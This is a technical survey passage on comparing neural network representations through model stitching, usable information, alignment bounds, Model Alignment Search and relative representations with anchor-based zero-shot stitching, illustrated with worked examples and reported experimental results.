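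A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations carry enough information for the receiver's task. This is a modest conclusion, because the raw pixels do too. The stitch also doesn't show that the sender uses that information. Suppose a sender's activations are $(a, b)$, its own later layers ignore $b$, and the receiver's task is to report $b$. The stitch can succeed because the stitching layer can pass $b$ on, even though changing $b$ would not affect the sender's own output.

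### A form that a simple map can extract

An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure of information that depends on who is reading. Let $Z$ be the activations and $Y$ the correct answer. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, each of which turns activations into probabilities for the possible answers. The lowest loss that the family can reach is

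$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big],$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss it can reach without the activations. The usable information is the difference between the two:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is Shannon's mutual information, which processing can never increase. With a smaller family of predictors, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does.

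The smallest example has two bits, $a$ and $b$, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The bits determine the label, so they hold one bit of ordinary information about it. The best a linear classifier can do is give each label a probability of 1/2, so the linearly usable information is zero.

Suppose a receiver has the same two activations as this sender, and its later layers compute $\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$, which equals the label. Stitching the sender into this receiver with the identity map gives a penalty of zero. A low penalty therefore shows only that a simple map followed by the receiver's later layers can extract the answer, not that a simple map can do so by itself.

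Almudévar and Ortega build this qualification into their theory. Their family contains the receiver's later layers $h$, either alone or after a permitted stitching layer $T$:

$$\mathcal{V} = \{h\} \cup \{h \circ T : T \in \mathcal{T}\}.$$

The theorem that the stitching penalty measures usable information is proved for this family of networks. The proof is short because the family contains only the networks that a stitching experiment compares anyway. The theorem gives the penalty a precise meaning, but it doesn't make a low penalty stronger evidence that the representations are alike.

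### The same information

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats, horses, cars and lorries, and the label is either "animal" or "vehicle". Two networks, F and G, have these activations:

| Picture | Label | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Animal | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Horse | Animal | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Car | Vehicle | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Lorry | Vehicle | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Networks F and G both output "animal" when the first number is positive. Stitching them in either direction works perfectly, even with the identity as the stitching layer. Yet F distinguishes cats from horses and G distinguishes cars from lorries, and neither makes the other's distinction. The best affine map from either network's activations explains only two-thirds of the variance in the other's, and a nonlinear map can do no better because the activations it starts from don't contain the missing distinction.

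Representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. It is sufficient because, if a permitted stitching layer can compute the receiver's activations exactly from the sender's, the receiver's later layers will behave as usual on any task. It isn't necessary because the sender and receiver can both perform the task while discarding different details that it doesn't require. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, pairs of layers with near-perfect representational similarity almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy when stitched. Many pairs with low similarity did too.

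Networks can differ greatly within these limits. Braun and colleagues found solutions for a two-layer linear network that gave correct outputs even though the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant.

Almudévar and Ortega also make a stronger claim, that perfect stitching in both directions is equivalent to functional similarity, which means that neither representation adds any information about the label once the other is known. They allow stitching layers of any complexity and assume that each network's later layers make the best possible use of its activations.

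This is true if the networks make no errors, but it can be false if they do. If the label is instead "horse" or "not a horse", one network could record only whether the picture shows an animal, and the other only whether it shows something large, meaning a horse or a lorry. Each network gives "horse" a probability of one half when its feature is present and zero when it is absent. Both have an average loss of half a bit.

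A stitching layer can turn "animal" into "large", or the reverse, without changing the loss. But the two features together identify a horse with certainty, so each network has half a bit of information about the label that the other lacks. Almudévar and Ortega prove only that the losses are equal, which doesn't imply that the information is the same.

The agreement measure that Athanasiadis and colleagues use would detect this difference, because it compares predictions image by image, and one network's predictions are uncertain for cats while the other's are uncertain for lorries.

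### Fine-grained and coarse tasks

F and G look alike when the task is to tell animals from vehicles, but they would not if the task were to name all four kinds of picture. Each would then have half a bit of information about the answer that the other lacks. In general, a stitch can reveal more when the task is more detailed.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that functional similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees it on any coarser version. Let $Y$ be the fine label and let $Y' = g(Y)$ be the coarse one, so that $g$ turns "cat" and "horse" into "animal". The probability of a coarse label is the sum of the probabilities of the fine labels it covers:

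$$P(Y' = y' \mid Z) = \sum_{y \,:\, g(y) = y'} P(Y = y \mid Z).$$

If the two representations give the same probabilities for every fine label, they must also give the same probabilities for coarser labels, each of which is a sum of fine-label probabilities. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, and functional similarity on that task is the same as representational similarity.

They tested the hierarchy on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the trained networks fixed and added a new linear classifier for the groups. Functional similarity was at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs that they attribute to noise in training.

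The theorem is about information, though, and the experiment measured relative accuracy, which doesn't have to follow the same rule. Suppose there are four classes, including cats, horses and cars. The receiver can't distinguish cats from horses, and the sender can't distinguish horses from cars. Each can name the class with 75% accuracy, and so can the stitched network, so its relative accuracy is 100%. On the easier task of telling animals from vehicles, the receiver is always right, but the stitched network still confuses horses with cars and is right only 75% of the time. Its relative accuracy therefore falls to 75%.

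The criterion for success also matters with language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined layers from base language models with layers from post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. No stitching layer was needed, because each pair had started from the same weights. Every combination produced fluent text, even though the study mainly found that post-training changes how models read out the information they represent. Fluency is evidently too coarse a criterion to detect this change.

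### The kernel-alignment bound

A low penalty doesn't show that two representations are aligned, but in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove a version of the converse, that alignment guarantees a low penalty. Their result uses kernel alignment, which is CKA without the first step of subtracting the means.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The loss is squared error, the stitching layer is linear, and the receiver's later layers are Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$, which means that moving the activations by some distance moves the output by at most $\kappa$ times that distance. Let $R$ be the receiver's own mean squared error. Let $U$ be the mean squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the sender's. Then

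$$R_{\text{stitched}} \le R + \kappa^2 U + 2\kappa\sqrt{UR} = \big(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{U}\big)^2.$$

The proof uses that best linear map as the stitching layer. Its output typically differs from the receiver's activations by $\sqrt{U}$, and the later layers can increase this difference to at most $\kappa\sqrt{U}$. The receiver's own output differs from the correct answer by $\sqrt{R}$, so the stitched network's error is at most $\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{U}$. A stitching layer trained on the task does at least as well.

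The bound is useful only if $\kappa$ is small. With $R = 0.04$, $U = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the stitched network's error is at most 0.09. With $\kappa = 10$, the limit rises to 1.44. If the labels are +1 and −1, always answering 0 gives an error of 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that the stitched network does better than that. The bound may often be this loose for deep receivers, since Mai and colleagues found that frozen layers amplified small errors from an early cut.

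Strictly, the bound depends on how well a linear map predicts the receiver's activations, and accurate prediction is a weaker requirement than high kernel alignment. Perfect kernel alignment makes $U$ zero. But $U$ is also zero in the two-unit example from the first section, because a matrix converts one representation exactly into the other, even though CKA is only about 0.86.

As Insulla and colleagues acknowledge, their theory shows that alignment implies successful stitching, not the converse. F and G show why the converse fails. If the later layers output the first number, then $R = 0$, $\kappa = 1$ and $U = 0.5$. The bound allows an error of up to 0.5, but the actual error is zero. Insulla and colleagues suggest that their theory can help explain the low penalties that Bansal and colleagues found between trained networks. It can do so only if a linear map predicts the receiver's activations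 well, and low penalties don't show that.

They also prove that if only a linear output layer remains after the cut in each network, the stitched network's error equals the sender's error with its best linear output layer. Success then depends only on the sender's features, as with the birdsong stitch at the last cut.

### The same computation

Even if two representations hold exactly the same information, the networks may have computed them differently. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of two numbers, each 1 or 2, contains one of each. One network sorts the list and checks whether the result is (1, 2). The other counts the 1s and checks whether the count is 1.

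| List | Sorted list | Number of ones | Contains both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | No |
| 1, 2 or 2, 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | Yes |
| 2, 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | No |

The stitch from the sorting network to the counting network maps the sorted list $(s_1, s_2)$ to $4 - s_1 - s_2$, which is always the correct count. The stitch in the other direction maps the count $c$ to $(1,\ 3 - c)$. This gives (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the sorting network correctly accepts only (1, 2). Both stitches are affine and have no penalty, and the sorted list and the count determine each other, even though one network sorts and the other counts.

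Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied a larger version of this task, in which a model must determine whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They designed four procedures based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

One way to compare two models is to make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants should follow the same procedure as the original. If the other model's representations are about as close to the original's as the variants' are, the two models can't be told apart in this way and the score is near 1. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

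Representations can therefore provide evidence about procedure, at least in networks built for the purpose. The comparison is informative because it measures how much representations vary when the procedure stays the same, a baseline that a stitching penalty lacks.

### Model Alignment Search

Another approach is to exchange part of the networks' activations and see whether their behaviour changes as expected. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 object tokens and then output the same number of response tokens. Suppose one network has read three objects and another has read seven. If both store the count in an interchangeable form, copying the count from the first to the second should make the second produce three responses.

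The method learns a matrix $Q_i$ for each network $i$, consisting of a rotation and a change of scale. This matrix is meant to gather the information that affects behaviour into a few coordinates. A matrix $D$ selects those coordinates. For networks of equal width, an exchange from network $j$ to network $i$ produces the activations

$$h^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_i h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q_j h^{\text{source}}\big).$$

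The target network keeps its other coordinates and continues from the new vector. Grant trains the matrices on exchanges within each network and in both directions between the networks, then reports accuracy for the direction that works worst. If $D$ selects every coordinate, the exchange becomes an ordinary stitch with a map that works in both directions.

This requires two things that stitching does not. The exchanged coordinates must control behaviour in both networks, so information that the sender carries but never uses should not be enough. The target must also work while it keeps the rest of its own activations, whereas a stitched receiver needs only one suitable vector for each output.

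The difference appeared in recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 matrix, but Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. Part of this gap may come from Model Alignment Search's stricter scoring, since Grant scored the stitch only in the direction it was trained.

The method also distinguished recurrent networks from transformers trained on the same counting task. The two had fairly similar hidden states according to CKA, but exchanges between them worked poorly. Earlier research had found that these transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so changing the state at one step doesn't change the count they use later. An exchange can detect this difference because it tests the effects of the activations.

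Results from a larger model were less clear. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But the non-toxic models matched toxic ones about as well as they matched each other, so a good match with a toxic model would not by itself show that a new model is toxic.

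Even a perfect exchange does not show that two networks hold the same information. F and G hold different information, but they would pass this test on the animal-or-vehicle task because swapping their first numbers always transfers the answer, both within and between the networks. An exchange shows that a stored value controls later behaviour, but not how the network computed that value.

The combined vector may also be abnormal, even when both source vectors are normal. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. The network could then produce the correct behaviour through a route it does not normally use.

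If the rotation were replaced with a more flexible map, stitches would succeed more easily, but their success would be harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align a network with any algorithm.

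## Relative representations and stitching without a trained connection

In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues joined networks without training a stitching layer. They rewrote each network's activations in coordinates that should be the same for any network that has learned the same structure, so later layers trained on one network's coordinates should work with another's. They call this zero-shot stitching because it involves no training for the particular pair of networks.

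The idea came from an experiment in which Moschella and colleagues trained the same autoencoder on handwritten digits several times, compressing each image to two numbers so that they could plot the results. The plots differed between runs mostly by a rotation or reflection, and distances between images stayed about the same. The random start of each run therefore seemed to affect where an image was placed but not its position relative to other images.

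### Coordinates made of similarities

Call the part of a network before the cut its encoder, and the vector $e(x)$ that it outputs for an input $x$ the embedding of $x$. Choose $K$ reference inputs $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the anchors. The relative representation of $x$ is the list of its similarities to them:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x), e(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(e(x), e(a_K))\big), \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

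The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose two anchors have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an input has the embedding $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5. Its relative representation is $(3/5,\ 4/5) = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Now suppose a second network has the same embeddings, but rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length. Its anchors lie at $(0, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the input lies at $(-8, 6)$. The input's cosines with the anchors are $12/20 = 0.6$ and $16/20 = 0.8$, so its relative representation is the same in both networks.

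This works for any orthogonal matrix $U$ and any non-zero scale $\alpha$, as García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, note. Because $U^{\top}U$ is the identity,

$$\cos(\alpha U z,\ \alpha U a) = \frac{\alpha^2\, z^{\top}U^{\top}U a}{\alpha^2\, \|z\|\,\|a\|} = \cos(z, a).$$

Relative representations therefore ignore rotations, reflections and a common change of scale, the same transformations that CKA ignores. Both methods start from similarities between inputs, but CKA condenses them into one score, while a relative representation keeps them as numbers that later layers can use. A relative representation always has $K$ entries, so it can also connect encoders of different widths.

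Other changes do alter the result:

| Change to every embedding | Relative representation of the input |
|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees and double | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Double the first coordinate only | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Add (1, 1) | (0.91, 0.98) |

Moschella and colleagues acknowledge the problem with shifts, but point out that networks commonly have normalisation steps that keep their activations centred. Uneven stretching is a harder problem. Rescaling individual units is one of the symmetries of a ReLU layer, so a network and a rescaled copy that computes the same function can have different relative representations. An affine stitching layer could undo both the shift and the stretch exactly.

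The formula also discards information. The embeddings $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have the same relative representation because the cosine ignores length, so two clusters in the same direction from the origin merge into one. With too few anchors, the formula also loses some of the direction. If there are as many linearly independent anchors as the embedding has dimensions, the similarities determine the direction completely and only the length is lost.

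### The zero-shot procedure

Zero-shot stitching takes four steps:

1. Choose anchors that both encoders can process. Most of the experiments below use between 300 and 768.
2. Run the anchors through each encoder separately and store their embeddings.
3. Rewrite the first encoder's embeddings as relative representations, and train a classifier or decoder on them. This is the receiver.
4. Replace the first encoder with the second, using the second encoder's own anchor embeddings to compute its relative representations. Leave the receiver unchanged.

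An ordinary pretrained classifier can't serve as the receiver because it expects raw embeddings. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) write in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* that the receiver must be trained "from scratch at least once" on relative inputs.

After that, adding another encoder takes very little extra work. Connecting ten encoders to one another's receivers would take 90 trained stitching layers, one for each ordered pair. With relative representations, each encoder only needs its own set of anchor embeddings. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis that restates the 2022 results with some corrections, Maiorca (2026) describes this modularity as the main advantage of the approach and the need for a special receiver as its drawback.

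### Parallel anchors

An English encoder and a French one can't sensibly process the same sentences. Parallel anchors are therefore pairs of inputs with the same meaning, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Each encoder compares its input with the sentences in its own language, so the first number in both relative representations measures similarity to the same content.

The anchors don't have to come from the task. Moschella and colleagues classified product reviews with parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors. In their word-embedding experiment, random anchors did about as well as anchors picked to cover the space more evenly. Later researchers have improved both the choice of anchors and the similarity function, though.

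Parallel anchors can link images to text. In *ASIF*, Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022) used 1.6 million captioned images as anchors to connect an image encoder and a text encoder that had been trained separately. To classify a photograph, they compared its similarities to the anchor images with each candidate caption's similarities to the anchor captions, and chose the caption that matched most closely. They kept only the 800 largest similarities for the photograph and each caption, and raised them to the eighth power, which reduces the noise from unrelated anchors.

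This involved no training, not even of a receiver. Accuracy on ImageNet was 60.9%, compared with 68.6% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The method reduces only the need for paired data, since both encoders had already been trained. The image encoder had also learned from labelled images, and accuracy fell to 53.0% with one that had not.

### Word embeddings

Word2Vec and FastText are two older collections of word vectors, learned from different text. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words found in both and used 300 of them as anchors. They then searched one collection for the vectors nearest to each word's vector from the other. A word scored 1 if the nearest vector belonged to the same word, 1/2 if the second nearest did, and so on. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other with relative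 representations, but 0 with the original vectors.

The original vectors are a very weak baseline, because their coordinates have no reason to agree. But the relative result is strong in its own right, since it requires picking out individual words rather than broad classes. Agreement about the surrounding words was looser. The lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 34% and 39% on average. (The 2022 paper describes these figures as the share of neighbourhoods that match exactly, which Maiorca's thesis corrects.)

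In the same test on CIFAR-10 images, with a small and a larger vision transformer, an image's two relative representations had an average cosine of 0.97, higher than the 0.86 for words. But the mean reciprocal rank was only about 0.3, and the neighbour lists overlapped by 11%. This is probably because transformer embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes all relative representations similar. A high average similarity between two relative spaces is therefore weak evidence that they agree in detail.

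### Image autoencoders

To test reconstruction, Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders on four image datasets, with five random starts each, and joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. They also tried variational autoencoders, whose training keeps the embeddings close to a standard distribution. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths, averaged over the datasets.

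| Network | Decoder from the same run | Decoder from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, absolute | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Autoencoder, relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Variational autoencoder, absolute | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| Variational autoencoder, relative | 5.22 | 14.97 |

"Absolute" means that the decoder received the embeddings unchanged. Relative representations lowered the error of stitched networks by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the network and dataset. The original paper reports a reduction of up to two orders of magnitude, another figure that the thesis corrects.

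Stitching still roughly tripled the error, and relative inputs nearly doubled it even without stitching, though the reconstructions looked almost the same. These autoencoders had also used relative representations throughout their training, so the experiment shows that one can build networks with interchangeable parts, but not that ordinary autoencoders already have them.

### Text classifiers

The experiments on text used pretrained language models as encoders. For the cross-language test, Moschella and colleagues took four models of the same design, one per language, and trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The table shows how a classifier trained on English reviews performed with each encoder. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 at best.

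| Encoder | Absolute | Relative, translated reviews as anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The classifier was not trained on Spanish reviews, yet it lost only about seven points on Spanish with translated anchors. Japanese was much harder. With only two classes, mismatched coordinates can also score well or badly by luck. When joined directly, the English encoder and Spanish classifier scored 33.2, while the French encoder and Japanese classifier scored 66.5, which is higher than the 63.9 the same pair reached with Wikipedia anchors.

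The natural alternative is a single model trained on many languages. On the harder task of predicting one to five stars, an English classifier on top of the multilingual model XLM-R scored 58.0 on Japanese reviews, while relative representations with separate models scored 37.3. Converting XLM-R's own embeddings to relative ones reduced its score to 48.5. The method is therefore useful only when two spaces don't already share coordinates.

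In the cross-architecture test, all the encoders were English models: two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

| Task | Absolute, own encoder | Absolute, swapped | Relative, own encoder | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (6 classes) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Encyclopedia topic (14 classes) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Review sentiment (2 classes) | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
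| Review stars (5 classes) | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Using relative inputs at all accounts for between one and six points of the loss, and the mismatch between encoders accounts for a further 12 to 17. Scores also varied widely around the averages. For encyclopedia topics the standard deviation was 21 points, so some stitches must have worked far better than others.

García-Castellanos and colleagues repeated the five-star task in English and French under harder conditions, with 1% of the data and a single linear layer as the classifier. They also fine-tuned the encoders. The French encoder scored only 31.2 with the English classifier. But the English encoder scored 23.5 with its own classifier on relative inputs, compared with 58.3 on absolute ones, so scores were already low without stitching.

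### Image classifiers

For images, Moschella and colleagues used four frozen encoders pretrained on large image collections: three vision transformers and RexNet, a convolutional network. The table shows each classifier's F1 score with its own encoder and the range of its scores with the other three, all using relative representations as input.

| Classifier trained on | CIFAR-100 (20 groups), own | Others | ImageNet (1,000 classes), own | Others |
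|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 80.2 | 53.3–59.8 | 72.6 | 37.4–43.8 |
| ViT-base | 91.9 | 76.8–84.3 | 78.9 | 30.8–48.3 |
| ViT-base with a ResNet stem | 90.8 | 79.8–84.7 | 81.9 | 53.5–62.2 |
| ViT-small | 88.9 | 75.4–81.2 | 76.4 | 37.6–50.1 |

Only the two ViT-base encoders have the same width, so they were the only pair that could be joined with absolute embeddings. This pair scored at most 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and less than 0.1 on ImageNet. Relative representations score far higher, but swapping encoders lowers performance much more when there are 1,000 classes to tell apart.

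Moschella and colleagues suggest that the RexNet classifier did worst on CIFAR-100 because RexNet's embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, more than the number of anchors. This explanation doesn't fit the ImageNet results well, since a ViT-base classifier scored lowest there.

A later replication casts more doubt on it. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, repeated the CIFAR-100 test with 300 random anchors and the same kinds of encoder. Stitched scores ranged from 53 to 82, against 82 to 93 for absolute embeddings without stitching, much as in the original. But the weak combinations, at 53 to 57, had RexNet as the *sender*, while transformers feeding a RexNet classifier reached 71 to 78. Swapping the sender and receiver labels in either paper makes the two sets of numbers nearly match, so one of the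 tables may be mislabelled.

Svendsen and colleagues also retested review sentiment across five languages. Stitched scores were 67 to 76, compared with 90 to 94 for the unstitched absolute classifiers. Maiorca and colleagues, who overlap with the original team, got weaker results when they used linear classifiers. Their average stitched score was 0.80 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.95 without stitching, and 0.30 on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 0.76. On film reviews it was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The basic effect replicates, but its size depends heavily on the task and the receiver.

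### Similarity of relative spaces and accuracy

If good networks have similar relative representations, a network's similarity to a good one should predict its accuracy. Moschella and colleagues tested this on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, by training models to predict each paper's topic. They trained one accurate reference model and about 2,000 others with different seeds, architectures and training settings, all without using relative representations. They then converted all the embeddings with the same 300 anchors and measured the average cosine similarity between each model's relative representations and the reference's.

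More accurate models tended to be more similar to the reference. Accuracy and similarity to the reference also correlated over the course of each model's training, with an average correlation of 0.955 among models whose validation accuracy reached 50%.

The 0.955 correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy and similarity both start low and rise as a model learns, and any two quantities that rise together over time are strongly correlated. The comparison between finished models is better evidence for the Anna Karenina picture, although a model that merely groups papers by topic would also resemble the reference. In practice, similarity has the advantage of needing no labels, but it does need a good reference model.

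### What zero-shot success adds

A stitching layer trained on the task can map the sender's clusters to wherever the receiver needs them. Smith and colleagues used such layers to get a network to classify random noise and to label every 7 as an 8. A zero-shot stitch has no training step to correct the mapping, so if the sender's 7s stand in the same relation to the anchors as the receiver's 8s, the receiver will label them as 8s. Successful zero-shot stitching is therefore evidence that the two encoders arrange inputs in similar directions, whereas a low stitching penalty after task training is not.

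There is still a connection between the two networks, but it comes from the anchors. Suppose both embeddings have $d$ dimensions and there are $d$ linearly independent anchors. Let the rows of $\hat A_f$ and $\hat A_g$ be the sender's and receiver's anchor embeddings, scaled to length 1. For a sender embedding $u$ of length 1, the receiver gets $\hat A_f u$. An embedding $v$ of length 1 from its own encoder would give it $\hat A_g v$. The two are the same if $v$ equals

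$$\hat A_g^{-1} \hat A_f\, u.$$

If this vector's length is not 1, no embedding from the receiver's own encoder could give exactly the same similarities, so the receiver gets an input unlike any it had in training. Whatever the vector's length, the method in effect applies a matrix that depends on the anchors and not on the task. The same anchors can sometimes provide a better matrix. In the stretched example, both $\hat A_f$ and $\hat A_g$ are the identity, so the stretch remains, although direct matching on the same two anchors would have removed it.

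The anchors also add information, because someone has to know that two sentences are translations of each other or that two encoders received the same picture. Without that knowledge, there would be no way to tell which directions in the two spaces correspond.

Even a perfect zero-shot stitch doesn't show that two networks hold the same information. Networks F and G from the previous section both separate animals from vehicles, but only F distinguishes cats from horses, and only G distinguishes cars from lorries. With a cat and a car as anchors, their relative representations are:

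| Picture | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, −0.71) | (1, −0.71) |
| Horse | (0, −0.71) | (1, −0.71) |
| Car | (−0.71, 1) | (−0.71, 1) |
| Lorry | (−0.71, 1) | (−0.71, 0) |

A receiver that outputs "animal" when the first number is larger than the second is correct every time with either network. Coarse tasks like this can hide differences between their representations, so retrieving individual words is better evidence of shared structure than classifying sentiment as one of two classes.

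The classification experiments all cut the network at the encoder's final output. Moschella and colleagues left stitching at several layers to future work, so they didn't test anything like stitching connectivity. In earlier experiments, late cuts were often easy to stitch because the sender had already grouped the inputs by class. This is less of a concern here because many of the encoders had not been trained on the classes in question. The language models, for instance, learned from general text rather than from star ratings.

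A failed stitch is harder to interpret than a successful one. The encoders may arrange inputs differently, or they may differ only by a stretch or shift that cosine similarity doesn't remove. There may also be too few anchors, or the receiver may be too sensitive to small errors. In one CIFAR-100 experiment by Maiorca and colleagues, relative representations scored 0.30, while an orthogonal map fitted directly between the embeddings scored 0.71, so most of that failure came from the method rather than the encoders.

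## Improving anchors and translating directly between latent spaces

To reduce the losses from zero-shot stitching, some researchers keep relative representations but improve the anchors or replace cosine similarity. Others use the anchors to compute a map from one network's embeddings to the other's, so the receiver can be an ordinary pretrained classifier.

### What random anchors and cosines lose

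Svendsen and colleagues find fault with both parts of the original method. Random anchors may leave parts of the space uncovered or repeat one another. Anchors at $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, for example, give every input the same number twice. The result also varies with the random seed. When they joined an English encoder to a Chinese sentiment classifier, the score had a standard deviation of 7.9 points over six seeds.

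Besides ignoring length and failing under uneven stretching, cosine similarity has two other problems. If all the embeddings lie within 10 degrees of a common axis, as in the narrow cones typical of transformers, the cosine between any two is between 0.94 and 1, and small errors can hide the differences. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to small changes in embeddings near the origin. Moving $(0.1, 0)$ sideways by 0.1 turns the vector by 45 degrees, while moving $(10, 0)$ by the same amount turns it by about half a degree.

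### Whitening

Svendsen and colleagues replace the cosine with a whitened inner product. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a network's embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The similarity between an embedding $x$ and an anchor $a$ is

$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu).$$

This is an ordinary inner product after whitening, which moves the mean to the origin and rescales the space until every direction has variance 1. Suppose a second network's embeddings are $Ax + c$ for an invertible matrix $A$ and a fixed vector $c$. Their mean is $A\mu + c$ and their covariance is $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, so the similarity becomes

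$$\big(A(x-\mu)\big)^{\top} \big(A\Sigma A^{\top}\big)^{-1} A(a-\mu) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

The matrix $A$ cancels, and so does the shift $c$. The whitened coordinates are therefore unchanged by any invertible affine map, whereas cosines are unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

For the input $(3, 4)$ and the anchors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the previous section, if the mean is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity, the coordinates relative to the anchors are $(3, 4)$. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding raises that coordinate's variance from 1 to 4, so the first similarity is still $6 \times 2 / 4 = 3$. The relative coordinates also preserve length, since without the doubling the input $(6, 8)$ has coordinates $(6, 8)$.

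In practice the invariance is only approximate. Inverting $\Sigma$ magnifies directions in which the data barely vary, where estimates are least reliable. Svendsen and colleagues therefore mix 15% of a uniform covariance into the estimated one. In the stretched example, this adjustment gives about $(3.2, 3.3)$ instead of $(3, 4)$.

A wider invariance also changes what agreement between two networks' coordinates means. Cosine coordinates agree only if the networks share angles between embeddings, whereas whitened coordinates can agree even if one network's space is a badly skewed version of the other's. An affine stitching layer can also correct for this kind of skew.

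### Learned anchors

Svendsen and colleagues also replace single-input anchors with weighted averages of embeddings from a support set, which is a set of inputs that every encoder has processed. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and every network uses the same weights, so the anchors still correspond. Averaging cancels some of each encoder's quirks. If these quirks behave like independent noise, an equally weighted average of 100 embeddings has a tenth of the noise of a single embedding.

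Training adjusts the weights to spread the anchors over the data, keep them close to perpendicular and control their length. A version with several encoders also brings the coordinates they give the same input closer together. This training excludes the encoder used in the test.

The table shows results for the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, using 300 anchors and the multi-encoder version. Each stitched score is the average F1 over the classifiers trained on the other three encoders.

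| Sender | Classifier trained on its own embeddings | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 81.6 | 54.4 | 78.4 |
| ViT-small | 90.3 | 74.0 | 88.1 |
| ViT-base with a ResNet stem | 91.5 | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| ViT-base | 93.2 | 80.3 | 91.8 |

No stitch scored more than 3.4 points below the classifier trained on the sender's own embeddings. In sentiment classification across five languages, the largest loss was 3.3 points, and the standard deviation for the English-to-Chinese stitch fell from 7.9 points to 0.3.

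These scores also suggest that, of the two conflicting RexNet tables, the original 2022 one is more likely to have the sender and receiver labels reversed. If the error were in this paper, RexNet's embeddings would score 88 to 92 with classifiers trained on other encoders, even though a classifier trained on RexNet itself reaches only 81.6.

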